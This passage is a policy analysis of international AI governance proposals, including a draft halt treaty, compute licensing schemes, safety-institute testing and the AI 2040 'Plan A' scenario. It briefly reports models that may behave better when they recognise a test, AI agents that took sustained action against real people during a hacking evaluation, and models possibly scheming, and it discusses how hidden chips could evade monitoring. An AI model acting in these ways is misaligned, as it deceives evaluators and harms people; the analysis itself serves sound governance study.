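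The draft mainly controls training. Once a model can do AI research itself, it can look for better algorithms while it runs, without a large training run that inspectors could catch. Interviews with human researchers would also reveal much less. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a later agreement would also need controls on running models, which would be more intrusive.

*The Closing Window* (August 2026), by Peter Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, describes such controls. Inspectors would have to either detect forbidden work, such as AI research, among everything else a model does, or verify that chips run only approved models. Barnett still assumes people could keep using existing systems freely, because these are not catastrophically dangerous. But he also counts as catastrophically dangerous any model that can substantially help develop a directly harmful one, so it is hard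 to be confident that the newest models are safe to leave unmonitored.

An agreement might still work while such models run only in their developers' data centres, where inspectors would already be watching the chips. It would become much harder to enforce if somebody released or stole the weights. A developer could promise to delete a dangerous model, but Barnett points out that nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

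A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored is 16 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1.28 terabytes in total, enough to hold such a model. If governments also had to control the running of models, they would need to lower that limit, but MIRI already doubts that inspectors can reliably find clusters of 16.

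## International licensing of compute

MIRI's critics want AI development to continue under control, and licensing large training runs is one way to do that. *A Narrow Path* also includes licences, mainly to support its 20-year halt. In the designs below, licences are the main safeguard, and development stops only if regulators refuse every applicant.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that certifies countries whose regulators meet its standards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines a similar body with an agreement to keep advanced chips from countries that do not comply. Scholefield and colleagues (2025) review treaty proposals and then propose their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced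 models. In all three designs, national officials examine individual models, and any international authority mostly checks on those officials.

| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP, as an example | 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | No figure; the safety institutes choose it |
| Who gives permission | National regulators | National regulators | National safety institutes |
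| Penalty for a country that does not comply | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Loss of advanced chips | None given |
| Timetable | Agreement on the structure within six months of a summit | Phases without dates, over "years or decades" | None |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues borrow their design from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization publishes standards and audits how well each country's aviation authority applies them, but it does not license pilots itself. It leaves other countries to act on the audit results. The United States, for example, can keep out airlines from a country that falls short. The proposed International AI Organization would likewise audit governments and leave companies to national regulators.

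To earn a certificate, a country might have to issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for each model above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to tell the regulator beforehand what data, hardware and training methods it planned to use. The developer or an outside assessor would examine the model's risks, and the regulator would control access to the model after release. The developer would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and past conduct. Any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind of licence, and could not rent those chips to an unlicensed company.

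Trager and colleagues offer both numbers only as examples, and the two do not fit together well. A data centre with 900 H100s would need no licence, but at half capacity it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 26 days. Trager and colleagues also leave open how risky a model may be and still get a licence, so governments would have to agree on that standard later.

Certifying countries helps protect trade secrets. An international inspector who examined a leading laboratory closely enough to judge its models would also learn how it trains them, and might take that knowledge home. National regulators could keep such details to themselves. But the organisation needs some of this knowledge to write good standards. Suppose an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute. The threshold would then be ten times too high, but explaining why could reveal the discovery to rivals. Trager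 and colleagues suggest that a country might recommend a stricter standard without giving its reasons, though they admit that others would find this less convincing.

Members would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse to import products that involve AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips. Punishing a violator usually hurts the punisher too, so each government hopes that another will do it. To prevent this, the organisation could make the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with the violator would lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues also cite a study which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects.

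This threat would work well against a small country that needs foreign markets and chips, but it is much weaker against the United States. If it lost its certificate, the other members would have to give up American models and chips or abandon the rules. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left, the agreement might weaken or collapse. The import rule would also be hard to apply, because a customs officer cannot tell which model was used to design a product.

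The licences would cover only civilian AI, not anything a state builds for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies and thought military arms control would take longer. That was reasonable in 2023, when companies did most frontier development, as they still do. But a government that found the licences inconvenient could avoid them by moving its most advanced project into the defence ministry.

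Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aviation regulators, however, have investigated crashes for decades and know well what makes an aircraft safe. Rules against money laundering may be a closer comparison. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries that complied with the international recommendations rose from 36% to 76%, but nobody can easily measure how much less money criminals launder as a result. A country could likewise have all the right AI rules while its companies built something dangerous.

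The six-month timetable also had a precedent in aviation. Fifty-two governments took about a month in 1944 to negotiate the treaty that founded the aviation body. Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would start a similar process for AI. Three years after Britain's AI Safety Summit, governments have not created the organisation.

### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, starts with national rules that would tighten in stages. At first, developers would only have to notify their government before a very large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as companies already do before launching a rocket. They would also need good security. Belfield notes that in 2024 no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone a foreign intelligence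 agency. Regulators could test a model during training and before release, and could block its release. A company that rejected this oversight could not build up a large stock of advanced chips.

Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would rise over time, so that the rules affected only the few companies training the newest models. MAGIC and MIRI would instead lower their limits as algorithms improve, to try to keep dangerous models covered. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI assumes, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 would take about 10²⁵ two years later. A developer could then build an equally capable model without a licence, even if the threshold had stayed at 10²⁶. Belfield's approach is cheaper for industry, but it relies on last year's frontier models being safe enough for anyone to build.

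An International AI Agency would harmonise the national rules, monitor how countries apply them, and help spread the benefits of AI. It would resemble the IAEA more than the aviation body, because it would monitor companies and data centres as well as governments and might eventually send its own inspectors. Belfield expects this to take a long time. The IAEA had no model agreement for the kind of inspections it now carries out until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

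The Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency its power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries may not export nuclear material to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield would apply the same rule to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply chain, so the agreement could start with very few members. A country they cut off could keep using the chips it had, but would fall behind as newer ones appeared. The administrative burden would be small. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip, and Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough for a basic registry.

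The agreement would put the most pressure on China, but Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China. He argues that China would still be better off than under the current export controls, because it could regain access to chips by proving that it complied. China would first have to let an agency it had not joined monitor its data centres. The United States would then have to sell it chips it now withholds for fear of Chinese military power, which a certificate of safe development would not reduce.

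A country cut off from chips also has reasons to smuggle them, make its own, or find algorithms that need fewer. Belfield replies that the existing export controls already create these incentives, and that smuggling is fairly small. This is a fair defence of the agreement compared with the status quo. Better algorithms are still a serious problem for it, and Belfield accepts that the case for all these institutions would be much weaker if training came to depend less on huge concentrations of chips.

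The last institution is a US-led project to train frontier models with allies and private companies. It resembles MacAskill's coalition, but allies would probably have no formal vote. The United States would consult them, and they could leave if they disagreed. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost and got some access while the United States stayed in charge. He estimates that a training run in 2030 might use 10²⁹ FLOP and need a data centre costing hundreds of billions of dollars, which even the largest companies might hesitate to build alone.

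If a pilot went well, chip makers would sell their best chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Licensing would then no longer be a middle course, because only one developer in the allied countries could use a licence. The American government would both lead that developer and decide whether to approve its training runs. The International AI Agency could oversee the project, but it would have to stand up to its most powerful member.

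### Where earlier proposals disagree

The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ on where to set the compute threshold and what should happen above it. Miotti and Wasil would begin regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. National rules have generally been looser. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs only above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have started at the same level.

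These plans would have treated DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, differently. Under Bilge's treaty, only a joint international laboratory could have trained it. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, DeepSeek would have needed a licence from a Chinese regulator. R1 falls below PauseAI's compute threshold, but PauseAI would also regulate models that developers expect to outperform GPT-4.

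Some researchers would replace or supplement compute with other measures, but none is easy to use. Inspectors have no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose levels of "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk instead of numbers. These are closer to what regulators care about, but regulators would still have to work out which level a model has reached. Proposals also differ on how often to revise a threshold. Miotti and Wasil suggest at least once a year, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler every couple of months. A treaty that needed all its members to approve each change could hardly revise thresholds that often.

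Another disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that it is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps people without expertise to make a biological weapon. The two approaches lead to the same decision if the evidence is clear. If it is unclear, a model would go ahead under Righetti's approach but not under Miotti and Wasil's.

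### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues respond to the dispute over numbers by letting the safety institutes set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. Developers above the threshold would face three kinds of audit. The institutes or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during training, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and its governance, including whether staff take safety seriously. The IAEA examines this at nuclear plants by interviewing employees and reading internal documents.

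If the institutes found a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure its developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory. It is stricter in both respects than several of the proposals it builds on, but it contains no penalty for a government that ignores the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives for joining, but the treaty includes neither.

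Scholefield and colleagues also say that the treaty will work only if both the United States and China join. This makes the audits difficult, because a government is unlikely to let a rival's officials examine the inner workings of its best models. They therefore expect that the institutes will have to accept each other's results. China would have to take an American institute's word that an American model was safe, and vice versa. The two governments might want international inspectors to check the institutes' work, and Scholefield and colleagues say that such inspectors could reduce suspicion, but the treaty does not require them.

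The treaty has no timetable. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that the public and policymakers may first have to see the risk differently, and that people may respond only to evidence of real harm. The paper therefore recommends that companies report harmful incidents, which could build support for action.

### What has become of the safety institutes

Both Belfield and Scholefield et al. expected to build on the safety institutes, of which Britain's AI Security Institute is the most developed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with attracting talented staff despite paying less than industry. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its work depends on companies' goodwill.

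The American institute matters more for licensing, because most of the leading developers are American. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could now soften its findings, though others think being closer to the president might bring it more money.

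American testing is also voluntary. The White House completed a framework in August for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing".

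The institutes' international network has also moved away from regulation. The institutes founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members include the United States, the European Union and Kenya, but not China. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". It would be hard to turn a body with those aims into one that China trusts to judge its models.

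The network still does useful technical work. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance on good practice, which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, getting the best performance out of a model and making results comparable. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October and will explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Common methods would help a future licensing system, because the institutes could not accept each other's results without them. But no member has given the network power to pause a training run, and the United States, whose consent matters most, now emphasises voluntary standards.

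### Judging whether a model is safe

An institute with plenty of money and legal power would still have to decide which models are safe enough. Pre-approval makes this especially hard because the model does not exist yet, so the regulator can only judge the developer's forecast. Tests during training would help, but by then the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and will press hard for permission to finish.

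The tests themselves are unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in how a tester words a question can greatly alter the result, and that nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, whoever runs the test.

Righetti points out another limitation, which is that passing a test for a dangerous skill doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. A model that fails is probably safe in that respect. As AI improves, models pass more of the tests, so on this argument regulators will find it harder to judge safety even if the tests stay as good as they were.

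Testing has also become riskier. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most of its testing about two months later, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The incident shows that evaluators may have to choose between a realistic test and a safe one, though it does not show that the institute's results were wrong. A licensing body that had to stop testing for weeks would have to decide whether developers could continue in the meantime.

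The guidance for evaluators also lags behind the technology. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science took more than a year and a half to produce *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which concentrates on automated tests of language models. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members will focus particularly on agents in their next round of work. By then, companies may have released several new generations of agents.

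There is also little independent checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes too far in arguing that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by AI companies or assessors they choose. The British institute tests some models itself, but companies decide whether to give it access. Licensing could fix this by making access compulsory, though it would not make the tests better at predicting what a model will do.

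### Risk limits from the nuclear industry

Defenders of licensing reply that regulators in other dangerous industries set a limit on risk and make companies show that they stay below it, rather than waiting for proof of safety. Scholefield and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which aims to keep a reactor's chance of serious core damage below one in 10,000 per year. The institutes could similarly ask an AI developer for a safety case, a structured argument that identifies the hazards and gives evidence that the risks are below the regulator's limit. Developers could use any kind of evidence, so they could replace today's tests as researchers invented better methods.

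This would at least force regulators to say how much risk they accept. But the nuclear figure would be a poor limit for AI. If regulators approved ten training runs a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a decade would be about 1%. They could choose a stricter limit, but would then have to estimate even smaller risks. Nuclear engineers can estimate such risks by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which they have recorded for decades, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems escaping human control.

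Some safety cases avoid this calculation by showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Britain's institute helped write a template for such a case about hacking. The template would be hard to use for agents like those that acted against real people in the institute's own test. Their developers would have to show that the agents would not misuse their skills, or that people could stop any attempted misuse. Research on both is at an early stage.

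Security and governance audits are more mature than model testing, and a regulator could use them to refuse careless companies while the science of testing improved. The audits would not help it decide whether to license a careful company whose model nobody understands. Belfield argues that a training run should not go ahead unless regulators are satisfied that the risk is low enough. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is less clear. It says that AI safety institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the model does pose such a risk. Many frontier models may now fall between those two standards. Approving them would make a licence little more than a registration, while refusing them would turn licensing into a halt, and governments would then need to know what evidence would end it.

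## AI 2040: Plan A

Under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China let companies build more capable AI up to a ceiling that the two governments raise together. Development pauses near the level of the best human experts and continues to superintelligence once people are confident that it will be safe.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race between AI companies would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. The group does not expect governments to do what the story describes, but it intends the consequences as predictions of what would happen if they did.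 Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States in the story makes only good decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests and tries to thwart the United States when that serves those interests.

The group wrote the plan as a story because it thinks most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, notes that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth. But a story gives each dispute only one outcome, so it can show how two leaders might reach agreement in 2031 but not how often they would fail to.

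### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

By the late 2020s in the story, new models have alarmed Washington, but analysts warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone. The president proposes joint regulation, and China agrees in 2029. Its leaders have similar fears, and they would be better off with an enforced tie because they are losing the race. Without the deal, somebody would have built superintelligence in 2030. Development stops completely for a short time while the two governments set up their controls.

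AI development speeds up again in the early 2030s. Existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train the models in monitored data centres, and people everywhere can use them. Both governments raise the capability ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Unlike a compute threshold, this ceiling does not go out of date, but regulators would need better tests than the safety institutes now have.

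In the mid-2030s the two governments pause AI development at systems about as capable as the most gifted people. Millions or even billions of these systems work on alignment, medicine and the economy. The world economy grows about 200-fold during the decade, and a yearly "citizen's dividend" rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This growth is meant to win over people who want fast progress, though some readers may find the figures absurd. Fast growth could also start a new arms race. Alexander calculates that if the American and Chinese economies started out equal and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, the American one would be about nine times larger after ten years. Countries therefore confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor.

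During the pause, companies keep the AIs in guarded data centres and monitor them constantly. If these measures stopped working at a lower level of AI ability, the pause would have to start earlier. One of the plan's authors expects these AIs to solve alignment within a couple of years, and says the story would span more years if they did not.

Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while politicians continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander says it comes this soon only for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long. Handing over this authority is awkward because the AIs will have done much of the research that persuades people to trust them.

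The MIRI draft would accept a halt of several decades. Plan A aims to finish sooner, partly because its supporters doubt that any such agreement can last. Alexander cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty that lapsed in 2026 after a suspension over Ukraine, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. The other two reasons are that better chips and algorithms would eventually let a university train a dangerous system unnoticed, and that some chips would stay hidden.

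### Finding the chips

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if each expects the other to cheat as much as it can. New chips are relatively easy to control because few companies design or make them. The two governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would check that they did.

Most existing chips are hard to hide because they are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station can produce. Investigators would trace the rest through the chip makers' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo put the figure at about 99% in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise.

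This may be optimistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that about 5% of frontier AI chips might be untraceable. Those chips are not necessarily in a secret government project, but a government planning to cheat would know some years in advance that a search was coming.

Owners would then move the chips into licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites". Each country could send auditors to the other's sites to install monitoring equipment and check it for tampering. Alexander says this equipment needs another one or two years of work. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would allow the data centres to reopen. Larsen's list of unfinished work includes equipment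 that would let an existing data centre run finished models but not train new ones.

Locating a chip is also easier than knowing what it is doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more modest system in which companies log every job their chips perform, so that outsiders can see how much goes to making AI more capable. They conclude that the basic version could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. Further measures might reduce the error to about 6%. Plan A's auditors would have much better access, but a 6% error at known sites would still conceal more computing power than the missing 1.5%.

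### Why the missing 1.5% allows about a decade

The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid as many chips as it could and used them to develop a dangerous military AI, the secret project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion that gave China a decisive advantage. The open programme has to reach safe superintelligence before then.

The estimate rests on how little computing power the secret project would have. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and companies use about half of them for AI research and development. The secret Chinese project has about 500,000, or 0.5% of the number companies use for this work. That is consistent with the 1.5% if China owns about a sixth of the world's chips, or 33 million. According to figures in Abecassis and colleagues' blueprint, China had about a sixth of the combined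 total for itself and the G7 countries in October 2025.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement was puzzled that the scenario seemed to imply the secret project would need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, when the companies were only about a year away as the deal began. One author replied that compute drives much of the progress, and that the project would have far less of it. If progress were strictly proportional to compute, the secret project would need 200 years to do one year of the companies' work. The estimate of a little over ten years therefore already assumes that better algorithms, including those that others publish, would make up for much of the shortage.

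If China hid 1.5% of its chips, a secret project would have about 500,000 H100s. At half capacity, these could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, some 17 times what xAI is thought to have used for Grok-3. If China hid 5%, the project would have about 1.7 million and need less time. A breakthrough that greatly reduced the compute needed for training would shorten the time further. The estimate of about a decade is therefore a central guess, and the two governments could not be sure they had that long.

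Chip wear and the chance of discovery might give them longer. Another reader pointed out that a secret project might lose most of its chips within about five years if it could not buy replacements. The authors also expect that spies would probably discover a project of this size. By 2040, they think, reliable lie detectors and ways of auditing AI systems without exposing private data could show that no such project existed. Neither tool is ready, and Larsen lists both among the technologies most worth accelerating.

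The same reasoning explains why Plan A builds so many new data centres. A reader suggested destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild if the deal collapsed. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would then give their owner a much greater advantage than in a world full of monitored AI, where they would matter little. The reader argued that a cheat under Plan A could take over existing robots and data centres, but without them would have to build its own where others could see them.

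### Making the research public

Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their AI research, including how they train their models, but not the finished models' weights. Other governments and independent researchers could then spot a dangerous experiment early. Dozens of companies in different countries could also catch up with the leaders, which would prevent any one company from having the only superintelligence.

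Publication is also supposed to slow the search for better algorithms. A company gains less from a discovery it has to share with its rivals, so it may prefer to spend its money on chips. The AI Futures Project wants progress to come mainly from chips because governments can destroy them if the deal fails, but can't withdraw algorithms that have already been published.

Publication might instead encourage research, because many researchers like to publish, and the chance to do so once helped DeepMind and OpenAI recruit. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found this argument compelling when a podcast host raised it, and said that regulators would have to do most of the work of slowing algorithmic progress. Plan A therefore needs controls on research as well as publication, though unlike the MIRI draft, it would not ban teaching and publishing.

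One critic thinks Plan A's main flaw is that it would require developers to publish their discoveries. The critic argues that somebody will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on ordinary hardware, and that limits on large data centres would achieve nothing once it was published. The critic would let American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories but make it a serious crime to share advanced results outside. One author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if governments had the will. Another participant asked how the deal could survive if both governments knew of the algorithm and each could use it in secret. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad, and valued secrecy mainly because it would buy time.

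Both policies fail if the algorithm exists and is easy to find. Publication makes the failure faster and more widespread. Governments that regretted publishing could stop releasing new results but could not take back the old ones.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A would let each government destroy the other's data centres, to deter both from leaving the deal and racing ahead. If one attacked, the other could respond in kind. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and has acknowledged that it resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under Plan A, however, each government would deliberately make itself vulnerable by putting its newest data centres within the other's reach.

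Without this threat, the end of the deal could be worse than the race it replaced. By then, companies in many countries would know how to build near-human-level AI and have enormous numbers of chips. If both sides lost their data centres, they would need years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate again.

The most detailed criticism is *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026). It points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is unmistakable. The United States and Russia each know that the other has radar stations to detect missiles. A dangerous step in AI research might be visible only to experts, who would disagree about it. Plan A would produce some clear signals, such as a country expelling the auditors or moving chips out of a monitored site. But if a company tried a risky new training method inside such a site, both governments could have all the facts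 and still disagree about whether it had broken the deal.

The critic adds that a government might destroy the data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on chips than America's, China might gain an advantage over America after both had lost their data centres. An unstable president might order the destruction during some other crisis. Leaders would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite one from their main rival, and they might reasonably refuse.

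The threat also becomes less believable as the economy comes to depend on AI. By the mid-2030s, destroying the data centres would wipe out much of both countries' income. A government might do that to stop a rival on the verge of superintelligence, but it would be very unlikely to do it over a missing report or an experiment that slightly exceeded the limits.

### What the Consortium would be

In the scenario, a group of countries called the Consortium makes these decisions. It requires public versions of AI to be made bad at AI research, extends monitoring to the robot workforce, and at one point pauses the development of more capable AI.

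"AI 2040: Plan A" illustrates how the Consortium makes decisions with an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release, which would be very valuable but would mean that regulators could no longer rely on tests done before release. Because the research is public, experts everywhere notice and begin to argue. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American ones want a ban. The dispute reaches the American president, who calls Xi Jinping. The two bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that will also apply in the United States, and their regulators work out the details. In general, the Consortium bans a practice everywhere if most nations think it is unsafe, with each nation "weighted by bargaining clout".

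That phrase describes a balance of power rather than a voting rule. No treaty text specifies how much influence Brazil has. Alexander describes the other countries as observers who do not really vote. They would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Alexander thinks their participation is not strictly necessary, since none of them can do much with AI alone. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo wants each country to regulate its own companies, without a single global regulator.

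The Consortium is therefore mostly a name for continuous bargaining between the US and Chinese governments. Its decisions bind other countries because those two governments want them to. The MIRI draft also gives each of them a veto, but it at least puts them on a council with written procedures. It is unclear what would happen under Plan A if Xi refused.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A half an agreement because it lacks rules for settling disputes. States usually sign treaties so that agreed rules, rather than power, will settle future disputes, as when members of the World Trade Organization take a case to its dispute panels. Plan A provides only for a phone call and, if that fails, the destruction of both countries' data centres. The critic suspects that the plan omits a procedure because any that satisfied the United States would probably be unacceptable to China. With only two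 members, neither could break a tie, and if other countries were allowed to, both governments would risk losing.

A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure if someone proposed one. The co-author added that even without one, public research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation, in which neither government can see what the other is building. That is a persuasive reason to prefer the deal to no deal, but the critic had also argued that the missing procedure would keep governments from signing, in which case the deal would bring none of these benefits.

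Small violations would be another problem, because an auditor's report does not compel anyone to act. A reader of the announcement imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Indian regulators are lenient and approve it. Some academics suspect that the model has become more capable and write to the American safety institute, which has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about biased models and a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time the institute raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later, a test suggests that models trained this way may be scheming more. The president would then have to threaten other leaders over an ambiguous score while also dealing with a war and a conference.

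The reader concluded that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and that the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules would gain. The factor is a guess, but the story shows a real weakness, because the dangerous method spreads even though nobody hides anything important or openly defies the Consortium. Governments might do better with penalties that apply automatically, without a summit or a bombing, such as fewer new chips for a country that breaks a rule.

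### Who could read what people ask AI

Auditors would check how chips are used by tapping the cables inside data centres, which would let them read the data passing through. By the 2030s in the scenario, people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. *Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this access to letting the government read every file on a person's computer.

Plan A includes some privacy protection. Worldwide, up to 100,000 H100-equivalents could serve customers without anyone recording their requests. Another 100 million could do so with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. If companies used all three allowances in full, about 0.1% of the computing power would offer a privacy guarantee of either kind. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid monitoring by running one on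 their own machines.

The critic's deeper worry is that the two governments could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the plan. Each can punish the other for secretly building superintelligence, but neither has a reason to punish the other for spying on its own citizens. Another participant argued more generally that, for any plan that limits the power of the governments carrying it out, those governments would prefer a similar plan without the limits.

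One author replied that surveillance would be worse in most other futures, where fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI and the public would know less about it. The author said the plan would still work with much more private computing and without the ban on open weights. Someone objected that terrorists could then use open models to engineer a pandemic. The author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped better defences would prevent the worst.

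Governments can already demand many conversations from AI companies, and may well ban powerful open models even without Plan A. Plan A therefore looks less extreme compared with the likely alternatives than with the present. But a government today usually has to ask a company for records and give a reason, whereas under Plan A it would have equipment on site. Plan A is open to far more private use than its caps allow, which suggests that the caps are tighter than the deal requires. Raising them would be an easy way to make the deal more acceptable.

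### Whether the two governments would sign

In the story, China joins the agreement because it expects to lose the AI race. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China's leaders will expect this. It puts the American lead in AI at about eight months, and notes that China leads in many other areas, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. A confident and rising power might not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to protect itself from a danger it does not believe in. One of Plan A's authors accepted that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but said that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to sign. In general, whichever country is falling behind will want a deal. But both have to want it at the same time, and a deal that attracts the country behind would take away the other country's lead.

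Another reader objected that the scenario treats China as a single actor. Plan A would make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer but might weaken Xi and the people around him, who would decide whether to sign. A defender of the plan answered that these leaders would be in far greater danger if the United States won the race. That is probably true if they believe superintelligence is near.

American politics may be just as hard. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted that the story assumes that by 2028 Washington's leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and of the race with China. The reader also thought it odd that the government never takes over the AI companies. It has legal powers to do so, the companies are unpopular, and a president who believed in superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. Under government ownership,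 the dozens of competing companies that Plan A relies on to spread power might not exist.

The plan's dates leave little room for delay. In the story, governments reach the deal in 2029, a year before somebody would have built superintelligence. Asked in July 2026 how recent models had changed the group's forecasts, one author gave a median of 2028 or 2029 and was unsure even of that. If the auditing equipment needs two more years, governments would have to start funding it well before they had agreed on anything.

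## A compute agency that states can override

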